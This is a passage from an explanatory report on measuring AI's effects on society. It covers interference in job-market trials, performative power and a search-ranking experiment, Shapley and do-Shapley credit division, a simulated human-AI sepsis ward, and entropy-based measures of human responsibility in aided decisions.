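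This works only if the old match would have continued, nothing else unusual happened to A, and B and C were unaffected. The last condition is difficult to meet with AI, which reached many countries almost at once. If B and C adopt AI too, the comparison is with a world that has their level of AI use. Studies of how ChatGPT has changed people's vocabulary have the same problem, because chatbots have spread across borders.

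### When one person's AI affects other people

All these designs can produce misleading estimates of AI's effect on society because of interference, where one person's use of AI changes the outcomes of people who don't use it. Suppose 100 equally able people apply for 10 jobs, and employers are twice as likely to pick an applicant whose letter an AI wrote.

| Applicants using AI | Chance of a job with AI | Chance of a job without AI | Jobs filled |
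|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 9.9% | 10 |
| 50 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | – | 10 |

A trial that gave the AI to half the applicants would correctly show that users were 6.7 percentage points more likely to get a job than non-users. Half of that gap is the users' gain and half is the non-users' loss, so the AI creates no extra jobs. Multiplying the gap by 100 applicants would wrongly suggest almost seven. Once everybody uses the AI, each applicant has the same chance of a job as before.

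Freelancer.com is a real case much like this. After the launch, the AI tool wrote about 17% of all applications. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work, although the tool may have helped individual users. The evidence on these totals is weaker than the evidence on cover letters because it comes from comparing one market before and after the launch, without a control market, and covers only the first few months.

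The tool affected people who never used it. Before the launch, a closely tailored letter was a good predictor of a callback. After the launch, this relationship weakened by about half. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could no longer take a tailored letter as a sign of effort. Careful writers who avoided AI therefore benefited less from tailoring their letters. Employers also gave more weight to a worker's record on the site, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

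One way to deal with interference is to estimate a model of the whole market. Galdin and Silbert (2025) did this for coding jobs on the same site in *Making Talk Cheap*. In their model, able workers can write a good application more easily, so before AI a good application indicated ability. They estimated the model on data from before AI writing tools spread, then calculated what would happen if applications carried no information. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Overall hiring would fall by only 1.5% and wages by 5%.

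Cui and colleagues saw no such fall in wages, but the two results are compatible because the real launch only weakened the signal from cover letters, while the model removes it and holds the rest of the market fixed. The model also depends on its assumptions about how workers and employers behave. Still, both papers suggest that AI can change who is hired much more than how many people are hired.

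Interference can also make a comparison understate the effect of AI. If an AI system helps one programmer fix widely used software, everyone who relies on that software benefits, but a comparison between programmers with and without AI would miss most of the gain. Researchers therefore cannot find the effect on society just by adding up the effects on individuals. They can reduce the problem by giving the AI to whole offices or towns chosen at random, so that most of the people who affect one another are in the same group. But they cannot do the same with a whole society, because they have no second one to compare it with.

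### Performative power

Instead of asking what an AI system has done, one can ask how much the firm that runs it could do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this for digital platforms. They define performative power, P, as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum runs over every participant u in U. U could be the viewers of a video platform such as YouTube, and |U| is their number. The investigator chooses an outcome z(u), such as how many minutes viewer u spends on political videos under the present algorithm. F is the set of changes the firm could make to that algorithm, and z_f(u) is how many minutes the same viewer would spend after a particular change f. These are potential outcomes, like Y(0) and Y(1) in the report example. The distance, dist, is the size of the gap between them, and E averages over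 chance. The sum divided by |U| gives the average gap per viewer. Finally, "sup" (for supremum) takes the largest average that any change in F could produce.

Suppose three viewers now spend 10, 20 and 30 minutes on political videos. One change to the algorithm would make these times 15, 15 and 30, and another would make them 30, 20 and 40. The first changes the times by 5, 5 and 0 minutes, an average of 3.3. The second changes them by 20, 0 and 10 minutes, an average of 10. If the firm has no other options, its performative power is the larger average, 10 minutes.

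No experiment could test every possible change, but because P is the largest effect any of them could have, the effect of any one change is a lower bound on P. As with the reports, an experiment can compare only group averages. A large trial of the second change would show average viewing rising from 20 minutes to 30, so P is at least 10. A trial of the first would show no difference in the average, because one viewer's extra 5 minutes cancel another's lost 5. The lower bound would then be zero, which is correct but uninformative. A small effect in one experiment is therefore poor evidence that a firm has little power.

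Hardt and colleagues illustrate the bound with an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by 0.0048 per showing, 21% more than the second slot's usual rate, so P is at least 0.0048 for that outcome.

To apply such a result to all users at once, we must again assume no interference. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) consider this assumption reasonable for search over short periods, since people generally don't see each other's clicks. It would be less reasonable for a chatbot's effect on political opinions, which people discuss with their friends.

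Performative power also depends on whether people can leave. In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and less when people have better alternatives. Two firms that compete with interchangeable services have no performative power in the model, though real services are seldom that interchangeable.

### The search experiment

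Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower bound for online search without help from the search companies. Their question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for promoting Google's own price-comparison service in search results and pushing rivals down the page.

The researchers built a Chrome extension that altered search results before the user saw them. For each new search, it chose at random between leaving the page alone and making one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. This caused a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people during their ordinary searches, almost all of them on Google. After the researchers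 removed unreliable data and each person's first four days, 45,625 clicks remained.

Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down to second, a 44% drop. In third place, it lost more than half its clicks. Another comparison used searches where Google displayed a box of shopping offers. The extension could not add boxes or advertisements, so it hid them on some pages to create the comparison world. Compared with those pages, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and the boxes and advertisements were shown.

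The extension assigned the arrangements at random, so the order of the results almost certainly caused these differences. It is less clear how far the exact figures apply to other people, because the researchers recruited the participants personally. The 66% figure also comes only from searches that had a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The sample for Microsoft's Bing was only about 600 searches, too few for a precise estimate.

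To show what this could mean for a business, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving when it is among the top two results. They take the 66% loss for the first position and reduce it by a fifth to allow for the second position. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's visitors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). This share would be much lower for a site whose visitors mostly typed in its address.

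The 30% is a capacity, not the share of the site's visits that Google caused. Google's ranking also did not cause 44% of the clicks on first results. People chose results partly for their relevance, since Google's first result attracted more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when the extension moved one of them there. The capacities of different parties need not add up to 100%, because a search company, a browser maker and the site's owner may each be able to redirect the same visitors.

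Performative power also differs from harm, as Hardt and colleagues stress, because the distance in the formula includes both welcome and unwelcome changes. In the terms used earlier, it is closer to a measure of control than of effect, and the firm that can change the algorithm has that control. A search company that never demoted a rival could have the same performative power as one that did so every day, although only the second would have reduced its rivals' traffic.

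## Shapley values and the division of joint effects

Causal effects don't always add up to the total, but a court dividing damages or a firm dividing a bonus needs shares that do. Either one needs a rule for dividing the interaction, which is 4 points in the report example. The best-known rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how the members of a group should divide what they earn together.

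To apply the rule, we imagine the contributors joining one at a time, note how much each adds, and average that amount over every possible order. The report has two contributors, so there are only two orders.

| Order of joining | User adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| User first | 4 | 6 |
| AI first | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The user gets 6 points and the AI gets 4. Each keeps what it scores alone and takes half of the interaction.

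For any number of contributors n, the Shapley value of contributor i is

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group, or coalition, of the other contributors, including the empty one. The value v(S) is the outcome when only the members of S take part, so the second bracket is what i adds by joining them. |S| is the number of members, and n! is the number of orders in which n contributors can join. The first bracket is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

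### The conditions behind the formula

This is the only formula that meets four conditions, which Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) list in an appendix to *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*. The shares must sum to the total. A contributor who adds nothing to any coalition must get nothing. Two contributors who add the same amount to every coalition must get equal shares. The fourth condition, additivity, is that if the outcome is the sum of two parts, dividing each part and adding the results must give the same shares as dividing the whole.

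Few people would object to the first three conditions, but other rules also satisfy them. One divides the report's 10 points in proportion to what each party scores alone, which gives the user 6.67 and the AI 3.33. This rule meets every condition except additivity.

Additivity rules out dividing a score in proportion to what each party earns alone. Suppose the score is the sum of a mark for accuracy and a mark for writing. For accuracy, the user alone earns 4, the AI alone 0, and the two together 8. For writing, the user alone earns 0, the AI alone 2, and the two together 2. Dividing each mark proportionally gives the user 8 points and the AI 2, but dividing the total this way gives them 6.67 and 3.33. The Shapley value gives 6 and 4 either way.

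Additivity is a requirement of consistent bookkeeping. It is reasonable to want an answer that doesn't depend on how the client lays out the marks, but someone who rejects additivity because they think the stronger party deserves more of the interaction is not making a factual mistake.

The Shapley value also responds slowly to the change that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues. When the improved AI scores 9.5 alone and 10 with the user, the user adds 4 points by joining first and half a point by joining second. The user's Shapley value is 2.25, or 22.5% of the score, down from 60%. The client's loss if the user leaves falls more sharply, from 8 points to half a point.

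If the AI reached 10 alone, the user's leaving would make no noticeable difference to the report, yet the user would still get 2 points. Those points come from the order in which the user joins before the AI. That may be a fair way to recognise what the user can do, but it would exaggerate their bargaining power.

### Who counts as a contributor

So far the AI has been a single contributor, but an AI system often consists of a language model and the software tools it operates, such as a search engine. Suppose neither the model nor the tools can contribute to the report without the other. The four scores stay the same, but there are now three contributors and six orders in which they can be added.

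The Shapley value can be calculated without working through all six orderings, because it divides each separable part of the outcome equally among the contributors who are all necessary for it. The user keeps the 4 points they earn alone, and the model and the tools split the 2 points the AI earns alone. The 4 points of interaction now require three contributors, so each gets 1.33. The model and the tools therefore get 2.33 each, and the AI side gets 4.67 in total.

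We could equally well split the user into a worker who writes and an employer who supplies the client's brief, where again neither is any use without the other. The AI would still get its own 2 points but only a third of the interaction, for a total of 3.33.

| Contributors | User's side | AI's side | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, AI | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| User, model, tools | 5.33 | 4.67 | 47% |
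| Worker, employer, AI | 6.67 | 3.33 | 33% |

The work done and the report the client received are the same in all three cases. If the AI's side has k parts and the user's side has m, and each side needs all of its parts to work, the AI's side gets 2 + 4k/(k + m) points. Adding parts to the AI's side moves this result towards 6, the AI's effect with the user, and adding parts to the user's side moves it towards 2, the AI's effect without the user. The choice of list can therefore move the AI's share across almost the whole range from which the averaging was meant to pick one value.

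Dividing a contributor into parts that are each essential can change the other contributors' shares. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proves that the other shares stay the same when the added contributor makes no difference to any coalition.

Allen's prize-winning picture is an extreme case because all of it depends on every party. The Shapley value therefore gives each party an equal share, which depends only on how many parties we count. If we count Allen and Midjourney, each gets half. If we add the artists whose work trained the model as a third party, each gets a third.

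One remedy is to divide the score between the two sides first, then divide each side's share among its members. The AI's side then gets 4 points however many parts it has. But somebody still has to decide which contributors belong to which side. If the AI searches an archive that the employer built, the archive could reasonably go on either side. Any published figure for an AI system's Shapley share should therefore come with the list of contributors, and figures from different years are comparable only if the list stays the same.

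### Why correlations give the wrong values

The formula requires the value of every coalition. In the report example we know these values because we invented them, but a researcher with records of finished work has to estimate them. The obvious method, averaging the outcomes of cases in which a coalition's members were present, can give credit to something that had no effect.

An abstract example from Jung and colleagues can be applied to an office. Suppose half the teams in a firm have both an AI system and an experienced editor, while the other half have neither. The client accepts every report from a team with an editor and rejects all the others, and the AI makes no difference. The average acceptance rate is 50%, so for an accepted report there are 50 percentage points above the average to divide. In the records, the acceptance rate is 100% among teams with the AI, teams with an editor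 and teams with both. Shapley values based on these averages give the AI and the editor 25 points each.

Jung and colleagues instead define the value of a coalition by an intervention:

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

Y is the outcome and E is its expected value. The "do" means somebody sets the members of S to the states they had in the case at hand, regardless of what would normally determine those states, and lets everything else run as usual. Giving a team the AI without also assigning it an editor leaves its acceptance rate at 50%, the average for all teams, so the AI now gets no credit and the editor gets all 50 points. Jung and colleagues call the result the do-Shapley value.

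The difference can be smaller. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model of pay in which age affects education, both affect seniority, and education and seniority affect salary. Each variable is either high or low. The model's equations imply that people with a high level of education have about an 82% chance of a high salary. If an intervention gave everyone that education, the chance would be about 80%. The first figure is higher because educated people in the model tend to be older, and giving people more education does not change their age.

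Another popular version of the Shapley value is flawed because it changes each variable while ignoring its effects on the others. In the same model, it gives age no credit, because age affects salary only through education and seniority. It would also give no credit to a developer's rule that affects users only through a chatbot's answers.

The do-Shapley value also avoids counting a refusal twice, once for the chatbot and once for its developer's rule. If imposing the rule has the same effect on the user as making the chatbot refuse directly, and doing both adds nothing, then whichever is added first is credited with the whole effect. Averaging over both orders gives each half. The two shares add up to the correct total, but the equal split comes from the symmetry condition rather than from any finding about the developer.

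The causes of an outcome can differ from the causes of a model's prediction of it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) developed an earlier version of the method that explains predictions. But a variable can improve predictions without causing the outcome, for example by cancelling out noise in another variable. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a case in which the earlier version wrongly assigns such a variable a negative contribution. An analyst who trained a program to forecast elections and then divided its forecasts among the input variables could make the same kind of mistake.

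### What it means to leave a contributor out

In the do-Shapley value, a contributor outside the coalition behaves as usual rather than being removed, so the amount divided is the difference between this case and the average case. The method therefore has the same main weakness as variance shares. The table below is for a report that scored 10 and that both the user and the AI worked on. The user works on half of all reports, as before, and the AI works on a growing fraction.

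| Reports the AI works on | Average score | User's do-Shapley value | AI's do-Shapley value | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 42% |
| 95% | 5.8 | 3.95 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 100% | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

When the AI works on every report, its presence is no longer unusual, so it gets no credit, even though the report would still score 6 points lower without it.

The solution, as with causal effects, is to choose one comparison world and keep to it. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) divide credit among the successive actions of an AI agent, and list three possible replacements for an action: a random one, the action of a fixed reference agent, or whatever the same agent would typically do. Under the third option, an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets no credit for anything, because the replacement is identical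 to the original. Li and colleagues use this option in training to find out which actions were better than the agent's normal behaviour. A fixed baseline of no AI is better for tracking AI's influence over the years.

If "absent" means removed, the calculation needs the value of coalitions that may never occur. With two contributors, the AI's Shapley value is half the sum of what it produces alone and what it adds to the output of people alone. For example, an economy might produce 100 with people and AI together and 90 with people alone. The AI's Shapley value would then be 5 if AI alone would produce nothing, and 30 if it would produce 50.

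It makes sense to estimate the figure of 90, because economies without AI existed until recently. But economists value output by what buyers will pay, and an economy without people has no buyers. An analyst could define its output as zero, or count the goods that automated factories would keep making and price them as if people wanted them. Evidence could not correct either choice, yet switching from the first to the second would raise AI's share from 5% to 30%, while the causal effect would stay at 10.

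Statistical methods have a milder form of this problem whenever a combination is missing from the data. Parafita and colleagues assume that every combination of the variables has some chance of occurring. This assumption fails if every firm in an industry uses AI, so any value for the workers alone is an extrapolation from the estimated model.

### The cost of computing the shares

The number of coalitions doubles with each contributor added. Ten contributors form 1,024 coalitions, 20 form about a million, and 100 form more than 10^30. With many contributors, analysts therefore draw joining orders at random and average what each contributor adds across them. Parafita and colleagues did this for a simulated case with 100 variables and 1,000 random orders, which took 26 minutes on a simple model.

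Many coalitions also have the same value. In the pay model, once an intervention has fixed a person's education and seniority, changing their age doesn't affect their salary, so the coalitions with and without age have the same value. By skipping such duplicates, Parafita and colleagues reduced the time from 26 minutes to 21. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for listing every distinct coalition and so calculating the shares exactly. In 156 real datasets, the number of distinct coalitions was often far below the maximum, though in the worst case every coalition is distinct.

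Witter and colleagues also reduced the number of checks needed to show that do-Shapley values are identifiable, meaning that observational data and a diagram of which variables affect which are enough to determine them. They proved that the values are identifiable if and only if each contributor's individual effect is identifiable. With 20 contributors, an analyst can make 20 checks instead of about a million.

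These results make the calculation manageable, so computing time is unlikely to prevent anyone from dividing up a social outcome. But they all start from a causal diagram that somebody has to supply. Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the diagram, and faster sampling would not correct the wrong shares those errors produce.

### A simulated hospital ward

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest application of Shapley values to a person and an AI working together. It uses a simulated intensive-care patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician either accepts it or overrides it with another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital before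 then.

In the main example, the treatment failed. At step 10 the AI had recommended mechanical ventilation, and the clinician accepted. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that if the clinician had given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Since it actually failed, the effect of that one change is 0.82.

The change could help through the patient's response to the drug and through the different decisions the AI and the clinician then make in later rounds. To separate these, the researchers first leave the treatment at step 10 unchanged but have the AI and the clinician act afterwards as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors. This alone raises the probability of success to 0.374, which is 45.6% of the effect. Letting the patient respond to the vasopressors as well adds the remaining 0.446, or 54.4%.

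These two percentages depend on the order of the steps. The patient's response comes second, so its percentage includes the whole interaction between the patient's condition and the later treatments. The researchers show in another experiment that the two parts, measured separately, need not add up to the total. They could have averaged over both orders, as Shapley's rule does, but they use the Shapley value only for the next step.

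That step divides the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician. The simulation changes only the AI's later actions, then only the clinician's, then both, and the Shapley formula averages what each adds. The AI's later actions account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for 19.1%. (To divide the patient's part among successive rounds, the researchers use a different measure, intrinsic causal contribution.)

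Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these figures to assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with this AI could be expected to foresee the patient's response and the clinician's own later decisions, but not the AI's. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10 (54.4% plus 19.1%).

The 26.5% figure describes how the AI would have reacted to a better decision, not the AI's share of responsibility for the failure. The list of contributors omits the AI's own recommendation at step 10, which the clinician accepted. To find out how much harm that recommendation did, a hospital would have to change it and see how the clinician responded.

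In 600 failed treatments, the researchers also examined 8,728 alternative actions that would each have had an effect of at least 0.8. The two parties' separate effects often failed to add up to the total effect, by as much as 95%, while the Shapley shares always did. As the clinician's trust in the AI rose, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. Anyone monitoring human influence would want to detect this trend. But a share of zero reflects only how the clinician behaves, because they could still override every recommendation.

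The method can also give an AI no credit for advice that people follow. In a second experiment, a language model instructs two simulated workers who deliver objects around a grid. When the researchers made one worker pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent that worker to a different destination. The worker got all the credit for what followed and the language model got none, because the model's instructions can affect the world only through the worker's actions. In the hospital, the AI does get credit, because its treatment goes ahead unless the clinician intervenes. The shares could therefore change if an office switched from having staff carry out an AI's advice to letting them veto it, even if every decision stayed the same.

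### The assumption about luck

The figure of 0.82 is for one patient who did not receive vasopressors at step 10. Calculating it requires an assumption about how the chance factors that affected this patient would have carried over to the other treatment, and that assumption can't be derived even from perfect statistics on both treatments.

Suppose 40% of patients improve on ventilation and 70% improve on vasopressors, and this patient did not improve on ventilation. If everyone who improves on ventilation would also improve on vasopressors, then of every 100 patients, 40 would improve on both treatments, 30 only on vasopressors, and 30 on neither. This patient is one of the 60 who would not improve on ventilation, and 30 of those would improve on vasopressors, so the probability that vasopressors would have helped is 50%. If improving on one treatment is independent of improving on the other,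 the probability is 70%. If everyone who does not improve on ventilation would improve on vasopressors, it is 100%. All three assumptions fit the same data, and no trial can show which is correct, because each patient's result is observed under only one treatment.

Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible results of each step are ranked and better luck never leads to a lower-ranked result, whatever the treatment. In the simple example, this gives the 50% figure. Li and colleagues assume instead that luck is independent whenever the situation changes, which would give the 70% figure. Each assumption is convenient because it yields a single answer.

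The ranking in the hospital simulation is a choice, so Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other rankings picked at random. The average patterns, such as the effect of trust, stayed much the same, but this does not test whether noise monotonicity is true. The researchers acknowledge that real systems often violate such assumptions, and they suggest reporting a range instead of a single number. In the simple example, the range would be 50% to 100%. Shares calculated from such ranges would no longer add up exactly.

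### From the ward to a market or an election

Triantafyllou and colleagues could replay the ward in a simulator that already modelled the behaviour of its only two decision makers. Nobody has such a simulator for an election. To divide the winning margin among, for example, AI-written advertisements, chatbots, a video platform's algorithm, the news media and the candidates' own campaigns, an analyst would need to know how each responds to the others. If chatbots had been silent, voters might have asked their friends or read more news, and the campaigns might have spent their money elsewhere. Those reactions determine the value of each coalition.

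The outcome also needs a precise definition. Suppose a candidate wins by 10,000 votes, and advertisements and chatbots each added 6,000 to the margin without interacting. If the outcome is the margin, each gets 6,000. If the outcome is who won, removing either one still leaves a majority of 4,000, so neither has an effect alone. Removing both would have lost the election by 2,000 votes, and the Shapley value gives each half of the victory. (Applied to votes in a committee, this calculation is the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power.)

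Five contributors can form 32 coalitions, but a real election shows the result for only one. Witter and colleagues' theorem reduces the causal checks to five, but each may fail. Jung and colleagues show that one sufficient condition is that no contributor shares a hidden cause with anything it directly affects. Campaigns routinely violate this condition because they advertise most where their private polling shows a close race, and what makes the race close also affects the vote. Researchers would need a randomised trial or a natural experiment instead.

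Markets offer more data because they produce many prices and hires. Galdin and Silbert's model of a freelance job market shows how to estimate the value of a coalition that never occurred, but it gives only one such value, for a single change in that market. A full division would need a value for every combination of contributors, with wages, prices and the number of applicants allowed to adjust.

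A randomised trial could measure coalition values on a smaller scale, without a causal diagram. With two technologies, researchers could randomly assign towns to have neither, one, the other or both, and the average result in each group would give one of the four coalition values. The towns would have to be far enough apart that the technologies in one did not affect the results in another. Three technologies would require eight groups of towns, and ten would require 1,024. Every group would still include people, so the trial could divide an effect among the technologies but not between the technologies and the people.

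## Information-based measures of human and machine contribution

Information theory offers a way to try to separate the contributions of AI and people using only records of what the AI recommended and what happened next. The method measures how well the AI's recommendations alone predict the outcomes, and attributes whatever they don't predict to the people involved.

This requires a measure of uncertainty, called entropy:

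H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible result of Z. The entropy of a fair coin toss is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time it is only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and for a two-headed coin it is zero.

Conditional entropy, H(Z|Y), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after learning Y. For example, Z could be how a fair coin landed, and Y a friend's report of it. If the friend is always truthful, no uncertainty remains. If the friend misreports one toss in ten at random, 0.47 bits remain.

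### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of responsibility as the fraction of the outcome's entropy that remains once everything about the automated system is known:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that finally takes place. Y₁ to Yₘ are the pieces of information the system collected, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selected. A share of 0 means that the system's variables completely determine the outcome, and a share of 1 means that they do not help predict it.

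Suppose an AI recommends approving half of all applications and refusing the other half, and an official then makes the final decision.

| What the official does | Outcomes that differ from the AI's recommendation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% | 0 |
| Reverses 1% at random | 1% | 0.08 |
| Reverses 10% at random | 10% | 0.47 |
| Decides every case by coin toss | 50% | 1.00 |
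| Reverses every recommendation | 100% | 0 |

When the official reverses 10% of recommendations, the human share is as high as 0.47 because rare events carry a lot of information. Recording which cases the official reversed would take about 0.47 bits per case, nearly half of what it takes to record the outcomes themselves.

The last two rows are more troubling. The measure assigns full responsibility to an official who tosses a coin. It assigns none to an official who overrules the AI every time, because the AI's recommendation still predicts every outcome.

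The human share also depends on how often the AI recommends each option. If the AI recommends approval in 99% of cases and the official still reverses 10% of its recommendations at random, the human share rises from 0.47 to 0.95. The official behaves as before, but the AI's recommendations now vary so little that most of the variation in outcomes comes from the reversals. An analyst who saw the share double might wrongly conclude that officials had become more independent.

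The model counts good judgment and noise alike as human contribution. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. The human share is 0.47 both for an official who reverses exactly the 10% of recommendations that are wrong, which makes every decision correct, and for one who reverses 10% at random, which lowers the accuracy to 82%.

Other measures avoid this by counting only information that could improve decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it would reduce expected losses if someone used it optimally. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar idea to measure what human decisions could add to an AI's predictions. By this standard, the careful official adds 10 percentage points of accuracy and the random one adds nothing, because random reversals are best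 ignored. These measures require an agreed definition of a good outcome, which exists for a medical diagnosis but not for an election.

### Keeping a human in the loop

Douer and Meyer applied their model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator sees each classification, has some independent information about the object, and makes the final decision. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the system is, so random decisions do not inflate the human share.

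The human share depends mainly on the detection sensitivity of the operator and the system, meaning how well each can tell targets from non-targets. Sensitivity is measured as the distance between the average readings for the two, in standard deviations. The human share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If both are equally good, the share is about 40% to 60%. If both are equally poor, it is higher, about 60% to 80%, because the system's advice is not very useful.

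These shares are low even though the operator can override every classification. An operator with much poorer information than the system should usually accept its classifications. Overriding them more often would raise the human share but lead to worse decisions on average.

The operator's share is higher if the system's designers had different priorities from the operator's. For example, the designers may have worried less about hitting civilians and set a lower threshold for calling something a target. In one calculation, where the system was three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share was below 10% when their thresholds were similar, but rose to between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten.

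Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading. Their model gives the operator the same share whether they must approve each attack or only have the option to stop it, because it ignores the time available to act. In practice, an operator with only a second to stop an attack would have less influence than one whose approval the system had to wait for.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

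Real people do not always use advice optimally. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested how closely the model predicts their behaviour by having 60 students play a factory quality inspector. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it represented an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification.

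The researchers made the task easy for half the students and hard for the rest by changing how much the heights of intact and defective items overlapped. Every student completed 100 trials with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one, and only the last 50 of each counted. The researchers calculated the measured share by applying the model's formula to the students' actual decisions. To measure felt responsibility, they asked students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

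| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted the order of the four measured shares correctly, but it was far off for low-sensitivity students with the accurate system. It predicted that they would contribute 12%, but they contributed 46%. Much of the extra share came from overruling a system that was better than they were, and they would have scored higher by copying the light.

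In a second experiment, 30 students with low sensitivity used two accurate systems, one with a suitable threshold and one so cautious that it flagged 65% of intact items as defective. The students' calculated share of the contribution was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and their measured share was 43% and 85%. As the model predicts, the students relied less on a system set for priorities that differed from theirs.

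Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation was 0.98 between calculated and measured shares, and it was 0.94 between measured shares and felt responsibility. Each correlation is based on only six averages and shows that the two measures rise and fall together, not that their values match. The students' ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed.

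Observers may judge responsibility differently from the people doing the task. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 60 students worked in pairs, with one doing the inspection task and the other observing. All the inspectors had low sensitivity. Their measured share was 81% with the less accurate system and 49% with the accurate one, close to the earlier results. The inspectors rated their own responsibility at 4.5 and 2.5, while the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so the observers adjusted their ratings less for the system's accuracy. Douer and Meyer warn that managers could similarly blame employees who were right to trust a system when it happened to fail. The participants were all engineering students doing a simple task, so these gaps may differ in size in real workplaces.

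The entropy formula can't assign responsibility for a single decision, because entropy describes a distribution rather than one event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two substitutes for examining past events. One compares what the person should have believed given all the evidence with what they should have believed given only the system's evidence and given only their own. The human share of responsibility is zero if the person's own evidence added nothing to the system's.

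The second substitute measures how reasonable the chosen action was. It equals e^(−d), where d is how far the action's expected result fell short of the best available action's. A shortfall of 0.1 gives a score of 0.90, and a shortfall of 2 gives 0.14. But the score depends on the units used to measure results. If an inquiry used units a tenth the size, the choice that scored 0.90 would score 0.37.

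### Information that people and AI share

Suppose the official reads the same application forms as the AI and applies the same rules, without looking at its recommendations. The AI's variables then predict every decision, so the measured human share is zero, even though the official would have made the same decisions if the AI had never existed.

Partial information decomposition was developed for such overlaps. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes using it to study teams of people and AI systems. The method divides the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts: what only the first gives, what only the second gives, what either one gives (redundant information), and what only the two together give (synergistic information). For the official who applies the same rules as the AI, all the information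 is redundant. The ResQu formula leaves redundant information out of the human share.

The official who reverses 10% of recommendations at random provides only synergistic information. Knowing that the official reversed a case helps predict whether the application succeeded only if one also knows what the AI recommended. The ResQu formula attributes all 0.47 bits of this information to the human. Attributing them to the AI would be equally justified, since neither the recommendation nor the reversal provides this information alone.

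With two sources, the decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, so researchers must add a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas note that some of the properties researchers want from such a definition are incompatible. The number of parts also grows so quickly that a full decomposition is impractical with six or more sources. Any such decomposition describes what predicts an outcome, which may differ from what causes it.

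### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, use a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. They measure an arrow's strength by imagining that somebody cuts it. The effect then no longer receives the real value of the cause. It receives a random value instead, drawn with the cause's usual frequencies but unrelated to anything else in the case. The strength of the arrow is how far this shifts the probabilities:

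Strength = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / P_cut(x)]

Here x runs over every combination of values the variables can take, P(x) is the combination's actual probability, and P_cut(x) is its probability after the cut. The strength is zero if cutting the arrow does not change these probabilities.

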